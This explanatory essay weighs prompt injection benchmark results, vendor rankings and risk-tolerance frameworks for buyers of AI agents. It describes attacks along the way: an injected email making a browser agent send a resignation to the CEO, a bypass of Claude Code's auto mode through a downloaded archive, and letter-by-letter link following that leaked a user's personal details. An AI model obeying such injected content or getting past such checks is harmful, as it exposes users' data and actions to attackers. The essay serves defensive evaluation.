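Shared failure also weakens the common sales argument that none of a product's many customers has ever had a breach. If the 1,000 companies' failures were independent, one year without a breach would put the 95% upper bound on each company's annual breach rate at about 0.3%. If a breach would hit all of them at once, that year is only one observation, and a product with a 50% annual chance of disaster would have no breach that year half the time.

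## Do rankings tell a buyer which product is safer?

A ranking can show which of two products did better in a particular test. If the gap is large and appears in several different tests, the better product is probably safer for most buyers, but it may not be safe enough for a buyer who can't accept a single successful attack. Sellers also choose what to compare their product with, which may be a rival's product, its previous version or a person doing the same job.

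### The order changes with the test

The Opus 5 system card reports results for four Anthropic models on four prompt injection tests. The figures below are for models with extended thinking and without added safeguards.

| Test | Opus 5 | Sonnet 5 | Mythos 5 | Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IPI benchmark, within 15 attempts | 2.0% | 5.9% | 2.6% | 5.5% |
| Coding, per attempt | 0.56% | 0.31% | 0.45% | 7.03% |
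| Computer use, per attempt | 0.54% | 2.25% | 0.82% | 7.14% |
| Browsing, per attempt | 3.70% | 0.93% | 29.7% | 31.5% |

Sonnet 5 ranks last on the IPI benchmark but first in coding and browsing. Attackers succeeded less than half as often against Mythos 5 as against Sonnet 5 on the IPI benchmark, but about 32 times as often in browsing. Three of the six pairs of models change order between the IPI benchmark and browsing, so for these four models the IPI ranking doesn't help predict the browsing ranking.

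A buyer could easily have made this mistake in June 2026, when Anthropic wrote in the summary of Mythos 5's system card that the model had achieved the best result yet on a Gray Swan prompt injection benchmark. Someone who read only that summary would have had little reason to expect the 29.7% that Anthropic published for browsing a month later.

Safeguards can remove the differences between models. With auto mode on, no browser attack succeeded against Mythos 5, Sonnet 5 or Opus 5. The browsing order in the table is therefore of little use to a buyer who will use auto mode, but a buyer who runs the same models through software without those safeguards should take it seriously.

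The gap between two products also depends on whether successful attacks are counted per attempt or per scenario. In browsing, attackers' success rate per attempt against Sonnet 5 is a quarter of their rate against Opus 5, but they broke 9 scenarios against Sonnet 5 and 11 against Opus 5. Chance could easily produce a difference of two scenarios.

Adaptive attacks can also reverse a safety ranking. In the browser tests by Chen and colleagues, the original injections succeeded in 0.49% of tasks against GPT-5.5 and 2.05% against Sonnet 5. After the attacker revised the injections, those rates rose to 65.23% and 30.66%. Kimi K2 fell furthest, from a tie for second place among seven models to last. In all, seven of the 21 pairs of models swapped places.

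The original rates correspond to about 5 successes in 1,024 tasks for GPT-5.5 and 21 for Sonnet 5. That gap is probably too large to be chance, so GPT-5.5 did resist the unrevised injections better, but its lead did not hold against an attacker who revised the injections that failed.

A ranking can also measure the wrong skill. Chen and colleagues asked models whether a page contained an injection, then separately gave them a task on the same page. Sonnet 5 flagged the injection in the first test but followed it in the second on 19.74% of pages, compared with 1.97% for GPT-5.5. A model's rank at detecting injections is therefore a poor guide to how it will behave as an agent. The detection ranking itself changed with the page's format, with GPT-5.5 ahead of Sonnet 5 on HTML and behind it on Markdown, a simpler text format.

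### The Codex comparison

The Trajectory Labs test provides the most striking comparison between rivals. No attack succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode. Anthropic published that result alongside a 5.83% attack success rate for GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Codex was running in Auto-review, its own mode for checking actions automatically.

Anthropic commissioned the test, and a company is more likely to publicise a comparison that it wins. But the design was fair to OpenAI in several ways. Trajectory Labs kept its scenarios from Anthropic, gave both products the same browser connection and ran GPT-5.6 Sol at its maximum reasoning effort, while the Claude models ran at high effort.

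The attacks were developed against Claude Opus 4.7, so Anthropic says that every model in the comparison faced them as unseen attacks. That is true, but Anthropic also built Opus 4.7 and may have fixed some of its weaknesses in the newer Claude models. Attacks developed against an older OpenAI model might have produced a smaller gap, or even a different winner.

A model's robustness score can depend heavily on which model the test attacks first worked on. Dziemian and colleagues reran successful contest attacks against other models. Attacks that had worked on Claude Opus 4.5, the most robust model in the contest, succeeded against each of the other models 44% to 81% of the time. None of the attacks that had worked on the open-weight Qwen model worked on Opus 4.5. A tester could therefore make Opus 4.5 look nearly perfect or merely good by choosing which model's attacks to use.

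Anthropic warns of the same problem with Gemini 3.1 Pro on the IPI benchmark. Contestants attacked that model directly, so its rate is probably too high relative to the others. Sharing attack data with developers can introduce a less obvious bias. Dziemian and colleagues give each participating developer the attacks on its own models and on open-weight models. This is good for security, but a developer that trains on the data may improve its model's next result on similar attacks more than the model's general resistance.

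The gap between Codex and Claude Code is also less certain than it would be with 720 independent attempts on each. A rate of 5.83% means 42 successful attacks, which could have come from as few as five scenarios because each was run ten times. If the two products were equally weak and each of five successful scenarios worked against only one of them, chosen by chance, all five would work against the same product about 6% of the time. The successes were probably spread across more scenarios, which would make the evidence for a gap stronger.

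The results without safeguards are clearer. Attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex's Full Access mode succeeded 19.03% of the time, which means they broke at least 14 scenarios. The average for the latest Claude models without safeguards was 0.09%. Most of Claude's lead in this test therefore came from the models, even though Anthropic published the comparison to promote auto mode.

The comparison may also have been out of date when it appeared. Anthropic notes that OpenAI had released a new version of Auto-review the week before, which could change the result. Rehberger then got past auto mode with attacks aimed at Claude Code itself. Unless someone tries as hard to break the new version of Codex, a buyer can't tell which product is harder for a skilled attacker to break.

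### A ranking from a security company

PromptArmor publishes a different order in FrontierBreach. It adds injections based on attacks its own researchers have found to tasks from GDPval, a benchmark of professional work. The attacker's goals include stealing data and installing ransomware. The top five are:

| Model | Attack success rate | Margin of error (95%) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 2.4% | ±2.2 points |
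| Gemini 4 Argon | 4.3% | ±2.9 points |
| GPT-6 Astra | 7.6% | ±3.8 points |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 10.0% | ±4.2 points |
| Claude Opus 5 | 10.0% | ±4.2 points |

The margins of error are too wide to confidently separate models ranked next to each other. The published percentages are all consistent with a total of 210 results per model. If that is the total, about five attacks succeeded against Carbon and about nine against Argon. Carbon's lead over the two Claude models is more convincing because its range does not overlap with theirs.

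PromptArmor's commercial interest probably affects how high the rates are overall more than how the models rank. The company benefits when every model looks vulnerable, but it has no obvious reason to favor Google's models over Anthropic's. A model developer that tests its rivals has the opposite bias, because it benefits from a low rate for its own model and a better rank than theirs.

FrontierBreach has limits as a buying guide. PromptArmor ran every model at medium effort, and a model's rank could change at the setting a buyer would use. A company whose agent writes code may also learn little from FrontierBreach's office tasks. Still, Opus 5 ranked behind three models from other companies, which would probably surprise a buyer who had seen only Anthropic's tests.

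### Newer and safer

It is easier to compare a model fairly with its predecessor, because one company can run both in the same test. Opus 5 had a lower rate than Opus 4.8 in all four tests in the first table. This is good evidence of a real improvement, but the improvement ranges from less than threefold on the IPI benchmark to about 13-fold in computer use.

The coding test may have favoured Opus 5 because it used attacks developed against other models, possibly including Opus 4.8. This probably explains little of the gap between the two, because the improvement was just as large in computer use, where the attacker worked directly on the test scenarios.

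Boris Cherny called Opus 5 "our least prompt injectable model yet", which is too broad because Sonnet 5 did better without safeguards in both coding and browsing. The results do support the system card's narrower description, "most robust Opus-class model to date". Anthropic has since called Mythos 5.1 its most robust model on the IPI benchmark. Given what happened with Mythos 5, a buyer who wants a browsing agent should ask for the browsing result before relying on that claim.

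Newer models are not always safer. In PromptArmor's test, attacks succeeded 31.4% of the time against Kimi K3 and 50.0% of the time against the newer Kimi K3.1 Pro, a difference well outside the margins of error. The success rate fell from 91.4% against Grok 4.5 to 33.3% against Grok 4.7. A seller could truthfully advertise this as a reduction of almost two thirds, but no cautious buyer should accept a product with the remaining failure rate.

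### What "ten times as likely" leaves out

On the IPI benchmark, Anthropic says GPT-5.6 Sol is ten times as likely as Opus 5 to be successfully attacked within 15 attempts. It also gives the rates, 20.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 2.0% for Opus 5. The ratio would be of little use to a risk owner without them.

*Helping Doctors and Patients Make Sense of Health Statistics* (Gigerenzer, Gaissmaier and colleagues, 2007) describes how people reacted to such a ratio in a 1995 British warning that newer contraceptive pills doubled the risk of dangerous blood clots. The risk had risen from about 1 in 7,000 women to 2 in 7,000. Many women stopped taking the pill, and an estimated 13,000 additional abortions followed in England and Wales the next year. The paper recommends giving absolute risks, preferably as counts of people. For the IPI result, that means 2 of every 100 attackers succeed against Opus 5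 and 20 of every 100 against Sol, if each makes 15 attempts.

A seller can make the same gap look large or small:

- Attackers succeeded ten times as often against Sol.
- The difference was 18 percentage points.
- Opus 5 resisted 98% of attackers and Sol resisted 80%, so Opus 5 was about 1.2 times as successful.
- With a single attempt, the rates were 3.1% and 0.2%, so attackers succeeded about 15 times as often against Sol.

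The difference in percentage points is usually the most useful of these for a buyer. With a gap of 18 points, choosing Opus 5 would prevent about one successful attack for every six attackers. Opus 5 and Mythos 5 differ by only 0.6 points, so choosing the higher-ranked model would prevent about one for every 170 attackers. These estimates hold only if the buyer's attackers succeed at the rates measured in the test, and they may not.

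Even knowing the difference between two rates, a buyer can't tell the chance of getting through a year without a successful attack. The table below shows that chance as the number of attackers grows, if each makes 15 attempts and succeeds or fails independently of the others.

| Attackers in a year | At least one success, Opus 5 | At least one success, GPT-5.6 Sol | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0% | 20.0% | 10 |
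| 5 | 9.6% | 67% | 7 |
| 20 | 33% | 99% | 3 |
| 100 | 87% | over 99.9% | 1.2 |

If a buyer cares only about avoiding any successful attack, the better product's advantage shrinks as exposure grows. With 100 attackers a year, both products will very probably fail at least once. But a buyer who can absorb individual losses would expect two successful attacks with Opus 5 and 20 with Sol, which is still a tenfold difference. The ranking is therefore least useful to a heavily exposed buyer who can't accept any failure, even though that buyer probably has the strongest reason to want the safest product.

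### The comparison with human reviewers

Claude Code used to ask users to approve many actions one by one, and auto mode replaces most of those requests with an automatic check. Anthropic compared the two in a controlled study of 1,053 paid professional testers. Each tester worked on a coding task in a test environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through, one approval request displayed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. The testers refused it 13.6% of the time, while auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands.

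Auto mode also did much better than the testers when compared case by case. It blocked 800 commands that a tester had approved, while testers refused only 6 that auto mode allowed. Another 110 commands, or about 10%, got past both. The testers caught only about one in twenty of the 116 commands that auto mode missed, so a second check by the same kind of reviewer would have caught almost none of them.

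Fatigue explains part of this. Testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more requests. In ordinary use, people approve 97% of Claude Code's permission requests but reject 39% of its plans, which suggests that they review more carefully when decisions are fewer and more meaningful. A trained reviewer who sees three payment requests a day might do much better than the testers, but the study includes no rate for such a reviewer.

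The study is good evidence that auto mode catches obviously dangerous commands more often than a developer clicking through routine requests. Willison (2026) accepts that conclusion but points out that auto mode still missed 11%. Humans missed almost eight times as many, but that is a low standard, so the comparison offers little reassurance.

The study did not test prompt injection. The research vendor changed only the text that the tester saw, so no attacker tried to make the command look routine or mislead the automatic check. In a real injection, the attacker can choose a harmful action that resembles the user's task, such as sending a payment to a slightly different account. The study does not show how often a person or auto mode would notice such an action.

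Anthropic also looked at real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety system had flagged for review. A model graded the harm in each one. Actions the user had not explicitly requested caused serious harm in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of the auto mode sessions. This supports the controlled study, but users had chosen their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work. The percentages also cover only flagged sessions from accounts that had agreed to share data, so a buyer can't use them to estimate the chance of harm in an ordinary session.

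### When a ranking is useful

A company that has already decided to deploy an agent can use a ranking to choose one, even if none of the failure rates apply to its own deployment. The ranking only has to be more reliable than guessing, and the evidence suggests that it usually is when the gaps between products are large.

*How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?* (2026) ranked six models on harmful requests, using 12 versions of the instructions for the AI model that graded the answers. On average, fewer than one of the 15 possible pairs of models changed order between two versions. The safest and least safe models almost never changed rank, and most reversals involved models in the middle with similar scores. The study did not test prompt injection and varied only the grading, so a buyer would probably see less stable rankings across different attacks.

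Dziemian and colleagues also found a largely stable order in their prompt injection contest. They hid the models' names from participants, and most models faced a similar number of attackers, so differences in effort probably don't explain the order. When they reran successful attacks on all the models, Opus 4.5 stayed first and the main pattern held, but Gemini 2.5 Pro, which had been last by a wide margin, moved ahead of two other models. Dziemian and colleagues warn against reading the attack success rates themselves as measures of security in real deployments.

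Buyers also can't use a general capability ranking in place of a security ranking. In the contest, robustness correlated only weakly with scores on a difficult science test, and the correlation could have been due to chance. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 had similar science scores, but attacks succeeded 8.5% of the time against Gemini and 4.8% against Kimi. Dziemian and colleagues think the developer's training methods affect robustness more than capability does.

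Rankings are especially persuasive when testers with different interests agree. Opus 5 had a lower failure rate than GPT-5.6 Sol on Anthropic's run of the IPI benchmark (2.0% versus 20.0%) and in PromptArmor's test (10.0% versus 33.3%). It also did better in Trajectory Labs' test. The size of the lead varies, but a buyer choosing between those two models could reasonably choose Opus 5. These results don't show that Opus 5 is safer than GPT-6 Astra, which had a slightly lower failure rate in PromptArmor's ranking.

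Publishing results can also push developers to improve. In February 2026, VentureBeat encouraged security leaders to base purchases on Anthropic's rates, and criticised OpenAI for not showing how its rates changed over repeated attempts. By September, OpenAI was publishing how often attacks on GPT-6 Astra succeeded within 15 attempts. Outside pressure may not have caused the change, but developers have more reason to publish and improve a number that customers compare.

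A ranking is more useful when it comes with a minimum standard. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (FAR.AI, 2026) estimates how much an attacker would have to spend to reliably jailbreak each of four models. Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each broke for under $300, while Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood the attacks. FAR.AI published the ranking with a list of safeguards that it thinks every developer should have, all already in use by some developers. The tests cover only jailbreaks, but a similar ranking for prompt injection could show buyers which product did best and whether any met the standard.

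### How a good rank can increase risk

A buyer may respond to a good result by giving the agent more freedom, and press coverage makes this easier. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* explains that the zero result depends on auto mode and that Sonnet 5 does better without it, but an executive who reads only the headline could conclude that restrictions are no longer necessary.

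Researchers call this response risk compensation and have studied it most in road safety. Peltzman (1975) argued in *The Effects of Automobile Safety Regulation* that drivers in safer cars drove less carefully, which cancelled out the benefit. But Cohen and Einav (2003) found in *The Effects of Mandatory Seat Belt Laws on Driving Behavior and Traffic Fatalities* that seat belt laws reduced deaths overall, with no significant sign of more careless driving. Risk compensation is possible but far from inevitable.

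Evidence about AI agents is indirect. Anthropic reports that by June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule approving some commands in advance, and that this share was growing by about 5 percentage points every five weeks. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks turned off. These figures show how readily people loosen controls, probably because they dislike interruptions. There is no sign that they were responding to a ranking.

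For those users, a well-tested safeguard could reduce the risk. Auto mode ignores the broadest of these advance approvals, and the payroll company Gusto adopted it because repeated requests were pushing engineers to turn off checks entirely. The danger is greater for a company that previously kept tight control of its agent. Anthropic promotes auto mode partly because it lets Claude work for hours without interruption, but this also gives the agent more opportunities to read malicious content. In the same announcement, Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves.

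Wider access can outweigh a better rank. Suppose a law firm's current agent can open one client's files, and each attacker has a 20% chance of hijacking it. The firm switches to a higher-ranked agent with a 2% chance and, because it trusts the ranking, gives the agent access to the files of all 50 clients. If a successful attack exposes everything the agent can open, the expected number of clients exposed per attacker rises from 0.2 to 1, even though each attacker is ten times less likely to succeed. The firm could have avoided this by setting the agent's permissions before it looked at the ranking and keeping them the same whichever product it chose.

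## What can "no failure is acceptable" mean?

Suppose the managing partner of a law firm tells the IT team that no failure of the firm's new email agent is acceptable. The partner might mean that no prompt injection may ever succeed. They might instead mean that a leak of client files would do so much damage that its probability must be tiny, or that client files must never leave the firm, even if an attacker takes control of the agent.

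These demands require different evidence. No seller can currently promise zero injections. A tiny probability is a sensible target for some losses, but a buyer can rarely confirm that a product meets it. The firm can sometimes make a particular outcome impossible, because that depends on what the agent is allowed to do.

### No injection may ever succeed

In December 2025, David C doubted that prompt injection would ever be fully fixed and called language models "inherently confusable". The phrase refers to the confused deputy, an older security flaw in which an attacker tricks a program into misusing its privileges. David C advises buyers to beware of sellers who claim to "stop" prompt injection.

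Two weeks later, OpenAI took a similar position in *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025), which compares prompt injection to scams and says it is unlikely ever to be fully solved. The post describes an attack that OpenAI's automated attacker found against its browser agent. A user asked the agent to draft an out-of-office reply, but the agent read a malicious email in the inbox and sent the user's resignation to the CEO instead. OpenAI trained a new version of the agent to resist such attacks. The company expects to keep reducing the risk, but says the nature of the problem makes it hard to give deterministic guarantees, which hold every time.

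These predictions are unproven. Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection*, goes further and calls prevention impossible in the general case, but adds that developers are getting much better at blocking specific cases. A commenter objected that the paper behind this claim was about jailbreaks, and that a different kind of model might keep trusted and untrusted text apart. The objection is fair, but it doesn't help a buyer who has to choose among today's products.

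The boldest claims on the other side came from Anthropic's staff in the summer of 2026. Cat Wu said the company had "pretty much mitigated every attack", and Thariq Shihipar wrote that the auto mode announcement should have been titled "defeating the lethal trifecta". The lethal trifecta is the combination of access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to send information out. The Decoder reported that Anthropic considered Opus 5 nearly immune to prompt injection in its own software.

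In the announcement itself, which was more careful, Anthropic wrote that auto mode relies on classifiers "and therefore does not eliminate risk". Near-immunity means that attacks rarely succeed. That claim is compatible with what David C and OpenAI said in December 2025, but it doesn't meet a demand for zero failures.

Others in the industry have continued to say that a zero failure rate is unattainable. In June, Ariel Fogel of OWASP, a software security organisation, called prompt injection an "unresolved problem" (Poireault, 2026, *Prompt Injection Remains Unsolved, OWASP Researcher Warns*). On December 2, Mick McNeil, the head of Deliverance AI, said that "no vendor can honestly promise to catch every injection" (Constantin, 2026, *Deliverance AI says banks stay accountable when their AI agents fail*).

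A long run of failed attacks doesn't prove that every future attack will fail either. In a public challenge, about 6,000 attempts failed to make an email assistant running on Claude Opus 4.6 leak a secret. Willison (2026), in *163 posts tagged "prompt-injection"*, took this as a sign that developers' training was working, but still advised against using an agent where an injection could cause irreversible damage, because a more sophisticated attacker might get through.

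Even zero injections would not guarantee that the firm's files were safe. In Johann Rehberger's attack on auto mode, the agent ran code that loaded a malicious file from a downloaded archive. As one reader pointed out to Willison, the model never followed hidden instructions from the attacker's website. The attack was therefore arguably not a prompt injection, but the firm would still have lost its files.

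The only reliable way to rule out indirect injection is to give the agent nothing that an outsider could have written or altered. But then the agent couldn't read incoming email, which is the job the law firm wants it to do. If the managing partner means zero injections, the firm should not buy the agent.

### A loss too large to risk

The usual way to weigh a rare loss is to multiply it by its probability. If B is the yearly benefit of the agent, p the yearly probability of a serious breach and L the loss it would cause, the agent is worth using when

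B > p × L

The right-hand side is the expected loss. Suppose an agent saves a firm £150,000 a year and has a 1% chance each year of causing a £9 million loss. The expected loss is £90,000 a year, so the firm gains £60,000 on average.

If a risk owner treats L as infinite because some losses have no price, every option has an infinite expected loss, and the formula can't be used to choose between them. No benefit could justify the agent if the probability of such a loss were above zero. But no benefit could justify human staff either, since they also send files to the wrong address and fall for scams. In Anthropic's study, paid testers approved most of the dangerous commands they saw. Doing without email has the same problem, because a missed message could also ruin a client.

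The risk owner could instead choose whichever option has the lowest probability of disaster and ignore everything else. This does rank the options, but it would require the firm to spend its last pound to reduce a risk from one in a billion to one in two billion. Hardly anyone would do that, which suggests that people consider the loss very large but not infinite.

Expected loss can also make a dangerous deployment look attractive. Suppose the firm in the example has £10 million in capital. If 1,000 identical firms used the agent, they would together save £150 million a year and lose about £90 million to breaches, so someone who owned all of them would be happy. A single firm can't average its results in this way. A good year multiplies its capital by 1.015, while a year with a breach multiplies it by 0.115. If savings and losses stay in proportion to the firm's capital, 99 good years and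 one bad one would leave it with

£10 million × 1.015^99 × 0.115 ≈ £5 million

The firm would end up with half its starting money, even though the agent was profitable on average. If the breach took all its capital, no number of good years could make up for it.

The firm's accounts can also leave out part of the loss. If a breach did £50 million of damage, a firm with limited liability and £10 million in capital could lose only £10 million. Its expected loss would be £100,000 a year, less than the £150,000 it saves. The full expected loss would be £500,000 a year, and clients and creditors would bear most of it. A risk owner who answers to clients should use the £500,000 figure.

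A firm that could be ruined therefore needs a limit on the probability of ruin as well as a favourable average. If the partners would accept a 1% chance of ruin over 20 years, the limit is about 0.05% a year. With 20 attackers a year, each could have at most about a 1 in 40,000 chance of ruining the firm. To support that figure, by the rule of three, testers would need to run about 120,000 independent scenarios without a successful attack. The partners' demand makes sense, but no published test of an AI agent comes close to showing that a product meets it.

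The 1 in 40,000 limit covers only attacks that ruin the firm. If one in 100 successful injections could ruin the firm, it could tolerate a success rate of about 1 in 400 per attacker. Reducing what an attacker can reach may be easier than making the agent 100 times harder to hijack.

### Tolerable risk

Safety regulators have long had to decide how much risk of death to permit in useful activities. Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) sorts risks into three bands, which it first set out for nuclear power stations. According to its *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, which covers sites with major accident hazards, risks in the top band are unacceptable and those in the bottom band are broadly acceptable. Risks in between are tolerable only if they are "as low as reasonably practicable", or ALARP.

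The bands depend on the annual risk of death. For workers, a risk above about 1 in 1,000 is normally unacceptable. For members of the public who have a risk imposed on them, the limit is about 1 in 10,000. A risk below about 1 in a million is broadly acceptable for both groups.

In guidance from the UK's Ministry of Defence (2013), "tolerable" has a narrower meaning than in ordinary speech. A tolerable risk is one that people live with to secure certain benefits, while keeping it under review and reducing it further when they can. An acceptable risk is one that society will take as it is. On these definitions, "no failure is acceptable" is consistent with tolerating a small risk of failure, provided that somebody keeps working to reduce it.

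The test for "reasonably practicable" comes from a 1949 court case about a coal mine. HSE's *ALARP "at a glance"* explains that an employer must adopt a safety measure unless the money, time or trouble it takes is grossly disproportionate to the reduction in risk. For example, spending £1 million would be grossly disproportionate to prevent five bruised knees, but not to prevent an explosion that could kill 150 people.

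The ALARP test is stricter than an ordinary comparison of costs and benefits. Suppose that stopping the law firm's agent from sending attachments to outsiders would cost £5,000 a year in staff time and reduce the expected loss by £3,000. An accountant would reject the change, but a firm that applied the ALARP test would probably make it, because £5,000 is not grossly out of proportion to £3,000. HSE gives no fixed ratio, but it allows costs to exceed benefits by more when the risk is larger. It accepts that accidents will sometimes happen even when a risk is ALARP, since only stopping the activity can remove the risk entirely.

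Aviation regulators set limits on the probability of a failure based on how severe it would be. The limit of about one in a billion per flight hour applies only to catastrophic failures. Under European and US guidance for large aircraft, the limit is one in 10 million for hazardous failures, which could kill a few people, and one in 100,000 for major ones.

The one-in-a-billion figure came from accident records. Historically, serious accidents happened about once per million flight hours, and aircraft system failures caused about a tenth of them. That gave a target of one serious accident per 10 million hours for all systems together. Regulators then assumed that an aircraft has about 100 possible catastrophic failures and divided the target equally among them.

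A buyer could set similar limits for money. Primatech, an industrial safety consultancy, describes criteria in which the tolerable frequency of a loss depends on its size. The law firm might tolerate a mistaken £100 refund every month, a £100,000 loss once in 50 years and a loss that closes the firm once in 2,000 years. But it can't simply copy the limits for deaths. In an update to its nuclear guidance, HSE noted that other industries were adopting the same approach but did not have to use the same limits, because people accept some hazards more readily than others.

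### An opponent who chooses when to strike

All of these limits require an estimate of how often something will fail. Accident records can provide one for a valve or an engine, because metal fatigue doesn't depend on who is on board. Past records are less useful for prompt injection, because an attacker can wait until the week before a merger, when the law firm's files are most valuable, and then send an injection that has already worked elsewhere.

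The probability of an attack also depends on the size of the possible loss, so multiplying an average probability by an average loss can badly misestimate the expected loss. Suppose a company has ten agents. Nine can each pay out up to £1,000, and one can pay out up to £1 million. If each had a 1% chance per year of being hijacked and paying out its maximum, the expected loss would be about £10,000 a year. But if attackers know which agent can pay out £1 million, that agent might have a 10% chance and the others almost none. The average probability is still about 1%, but the expected loss is about £100,000 a year.

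Cox (2008) makes this argument about terrorism in *Some Limitations of "Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence" for Risk Analysis of Terrorist Attacks*. Multiplying the three terms ignores the correlations between them. Cox recommends modelling how attackers pursue their goals as they learn, because assigning probabilities directly to their actions can produce ambiguous or mistaken estimates.

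Parts of the safety approach still work against an attacker. HSE's *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001) recommends planning for a credible scenario, up to the worst case possible, when people can't estimate a probability. For example, a regulator may assume that a suspected carcinogen is one and control it accordingly. A buyer can likewise assume that an injection has succeeded and work out what the attacker could do next. HSE also requires stricter measures as uncertainty grows, especially if the harm would be irreversible, and considers a ban when the benefits can't justify the risk.

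Aviation has a rule that applies even better here, which is that no single failure, however improbable, may cause a catastrophe. Engineers have to assume that any one part will fail and design the aircraft to survive it. If a buyer treats the language model as one such part, the numerical limit matters less, because the design has to prevent a disaster even when the model follows the attacker's instructions.

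The ALARP test is also still useful, since a cheap restriction on the agent is worth having across a wide range of attack probabilities. But a buyer should be suspicious of any claim that an injection risk falls in the "broadly acceptable" band, because a newly published attack technique could make a correct estimate wrong within a week.

### Outcomes that must be impossible

A language model produces text, including requests to use a tool, and other software controls whether each request is carried out. If the law firm's agent has no tool for making payments and no indirect way to reach one, an attacker who fully controls the model still can't make it pay anyone. This guarantee comes from the system around the model, so it doesn't depend on the attack success rate.

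This is why a system can sometimes fully meet a demand that certain outcomes be impossible. Nobody can check how a model will respond to every email an attacker might write. But the list of a system's tools and permissions is much shorter, and an engineer can often check all of it. David C therefore recommends safeguards that limit what the system can do and don't rely on a language model.

Companies already limit the harm an employee can do when deceived. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) compares an agent to a customer support worker who can give refunds. The employer expects some customers to lie, so its software limits how much the worker can refund each customer.

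A limit on refunds per customer can still allow a large total loss. Suppose the software enforces a maximum refund of £50 per customer and the company has 10,000 customers. A hijacked agent could give away £500,000 in total. If the company can't afford to lose more than £5,000 in a day, it needs a daily limit on total refunds.

Some rules sound absolute but still depend on a model's judgement. Anthropic designed auto mode's classifier never to approve actions in certain categories, such as sending a company's code or secrets to an outside destination. This sensible precaution makes a leak less likely, but a leak is still possible because the classifier can fail to recognise that an action belongs in one of those categories.

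Rules that don't depend on a model can also have gaps. Claude's tool for reading web pages was supposed to open only addresses that the user had typed or that a search had returned. This would stop an attacker from getting Claude to visit a web address containing private data. But the tool could also follow links on pages it had already opened. Willison describes how Ayush Paul built a website with a link for each letter of the alphabet and got Claude to reveal the user's name, home city and employer by following the links one at a time to spell them out. Anthropic has since stopped the tool from following such links.

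The law firm therefore has to consider every route to the forbidden outcome, including routes that involve people. An agent with no access to payments could still give a partner a false summary of an invoice, and the partner could pay the wrong account. A guarantee about the agent's permissions doesn't cover what people do with the agent's answers. The guarantee also holds only if the software that enforces the permissions works correctly, although engineers have far more experience testing such software than testing language models.

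The firm can't rule out some outcomes because they involve the same actions as the agent's job. If it wants an agent to send documents to new clients without approval, it can't also prevent the agent from ever sending a document to a stranger. The firm has to make the agent less useful or accept some probability that this will happen.

### Why people want zero

People often prefer to eliminate one risk completely even when another option would reduce total risk more. Psychologists call this zero-risk bias. Baron, Gowda and Kunreuther (1993) studied it in *Attitudes Toward Managing Hazardous Waste* using two imaginary waste sites, one causing eight cases of cancer a year and the other four. Two of the clean-up plans each prevented six cases. A third prevented only five but brought the smaller site to zero. Yet 42% of respondents ranked the third plan above at least one of the others.

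People also value certainty highly when they buy protection. In *Probabilistic Insurance* (1997), Wakker, Thaler and Tversky asked people how much cheaper an insurance policy would have to be if there were a 1% chance that the insurer would not pay a valid claim. People typically wanted a discount of more than 20%, although a little over 1% would roughly cover the difference in value.

A software buyer can easily make the same mistake. Suppose a company expects one hijacking a year through its calendar agent and eight through its invoice agent. For the same price, it can eliminate the calendar risk or halve the invoice risk. Halving the invoice risk would prevent four hijackings a year instead of one, but eliminating calendar attacks sounds better in a report to the board. The same preference for eliminating a risk benefits a seller whose test found no successful attacks.

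Wanting zero risk can be rational rather than a bias, though. Once a company removes a permission, it no longer has to monitor how the agent uses it or train staff to spot misuse. Those savings can justify paying extra to eliminate the last of the risk.

Absolute rules are also easier to keep. In *Arms and Influence*, Schelling (1966) argued that a ban on all poison gas is simple, while an agreement to allow some gas leads to arguments about how much, where and in what circumstances. Similarly, everyone in a company can understand "the agent has no access to the payment system", but under a limit of 0.05% a year, each department can argue that its own exception would add almost nothing.

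Such exceptions can accumulate without anyone noticing. Engineers had seen damage to the rubber seals in the space shuttle's booster rockets on several flights before Challenger broke apart in 1986. Each safe return made the damage seem more normal. Willison predicted a "challenger disaster" for coding agents in 2026 because people who use agents carelessly and get away with it may take larger risks. A fixed rule helps because a run of good luck is not a reason to change it.

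The main danger of an absolute rule is that it can cover too much. The Delaney clause, passed by the US Congress in 1958, banned any food additive that caused cancer in people or animals. As laboratories learned to detect smaller traces, the ban began to apply to pesticide residues that posed very little risk, and Congress exempted them in 1996. Similarly, a company that forbade its agent to send any data outside would prevent it from answering customers. Absolute rules work best for a few outcomes that are both disastrous and unnecessary for the job.

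They also make it clearer who is responsible. McNeil told Constantin that banks remain accountable when their AI agents fail, but a bank still has to decide who inside the bank answers for the failure. If the rule is that an agent has no access to payments and the agent makes one, investigators can ask who gave it access. If the rule is a 0.05% limit, a single bad payment doesn't show that anyone broke it.

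## Can a deployment limit the harm of a successful injection?

A deployment can limit the harm, and some limits work no matter how often attackers hijack the agent. The company that deploys an agent decides which files it can open, which tools it can use and where it can send data. An attacker who hijacks the agent can usually do only what the company has allowed the agent to do. So the buyer can ask what a hijacked agent could do, as well as how often attackers will hijack it.

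The expected yearly loss is roughly

expected loss = number of attacks × success rate × average loss per success

Published figures measure how often attacks succeed, and that rate can rise sharply when attackers adapt. A deployment limit reduces the harm each successful attack can do, and the buyer can check it by assuming that every attack succeeds. If a law firm's email agent can open only one client's folder, a hijacking can expose only that folder. The firm might still find this unacceptable, but it knows how much could be exposed without having to run any attacks.

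### The lethal trifecta and the Rule of Two

*The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025) offers a simple test for the risk of data theft. An attacker can steal data only if the agent has access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to send data out, so removing any one of these prevents the theft.

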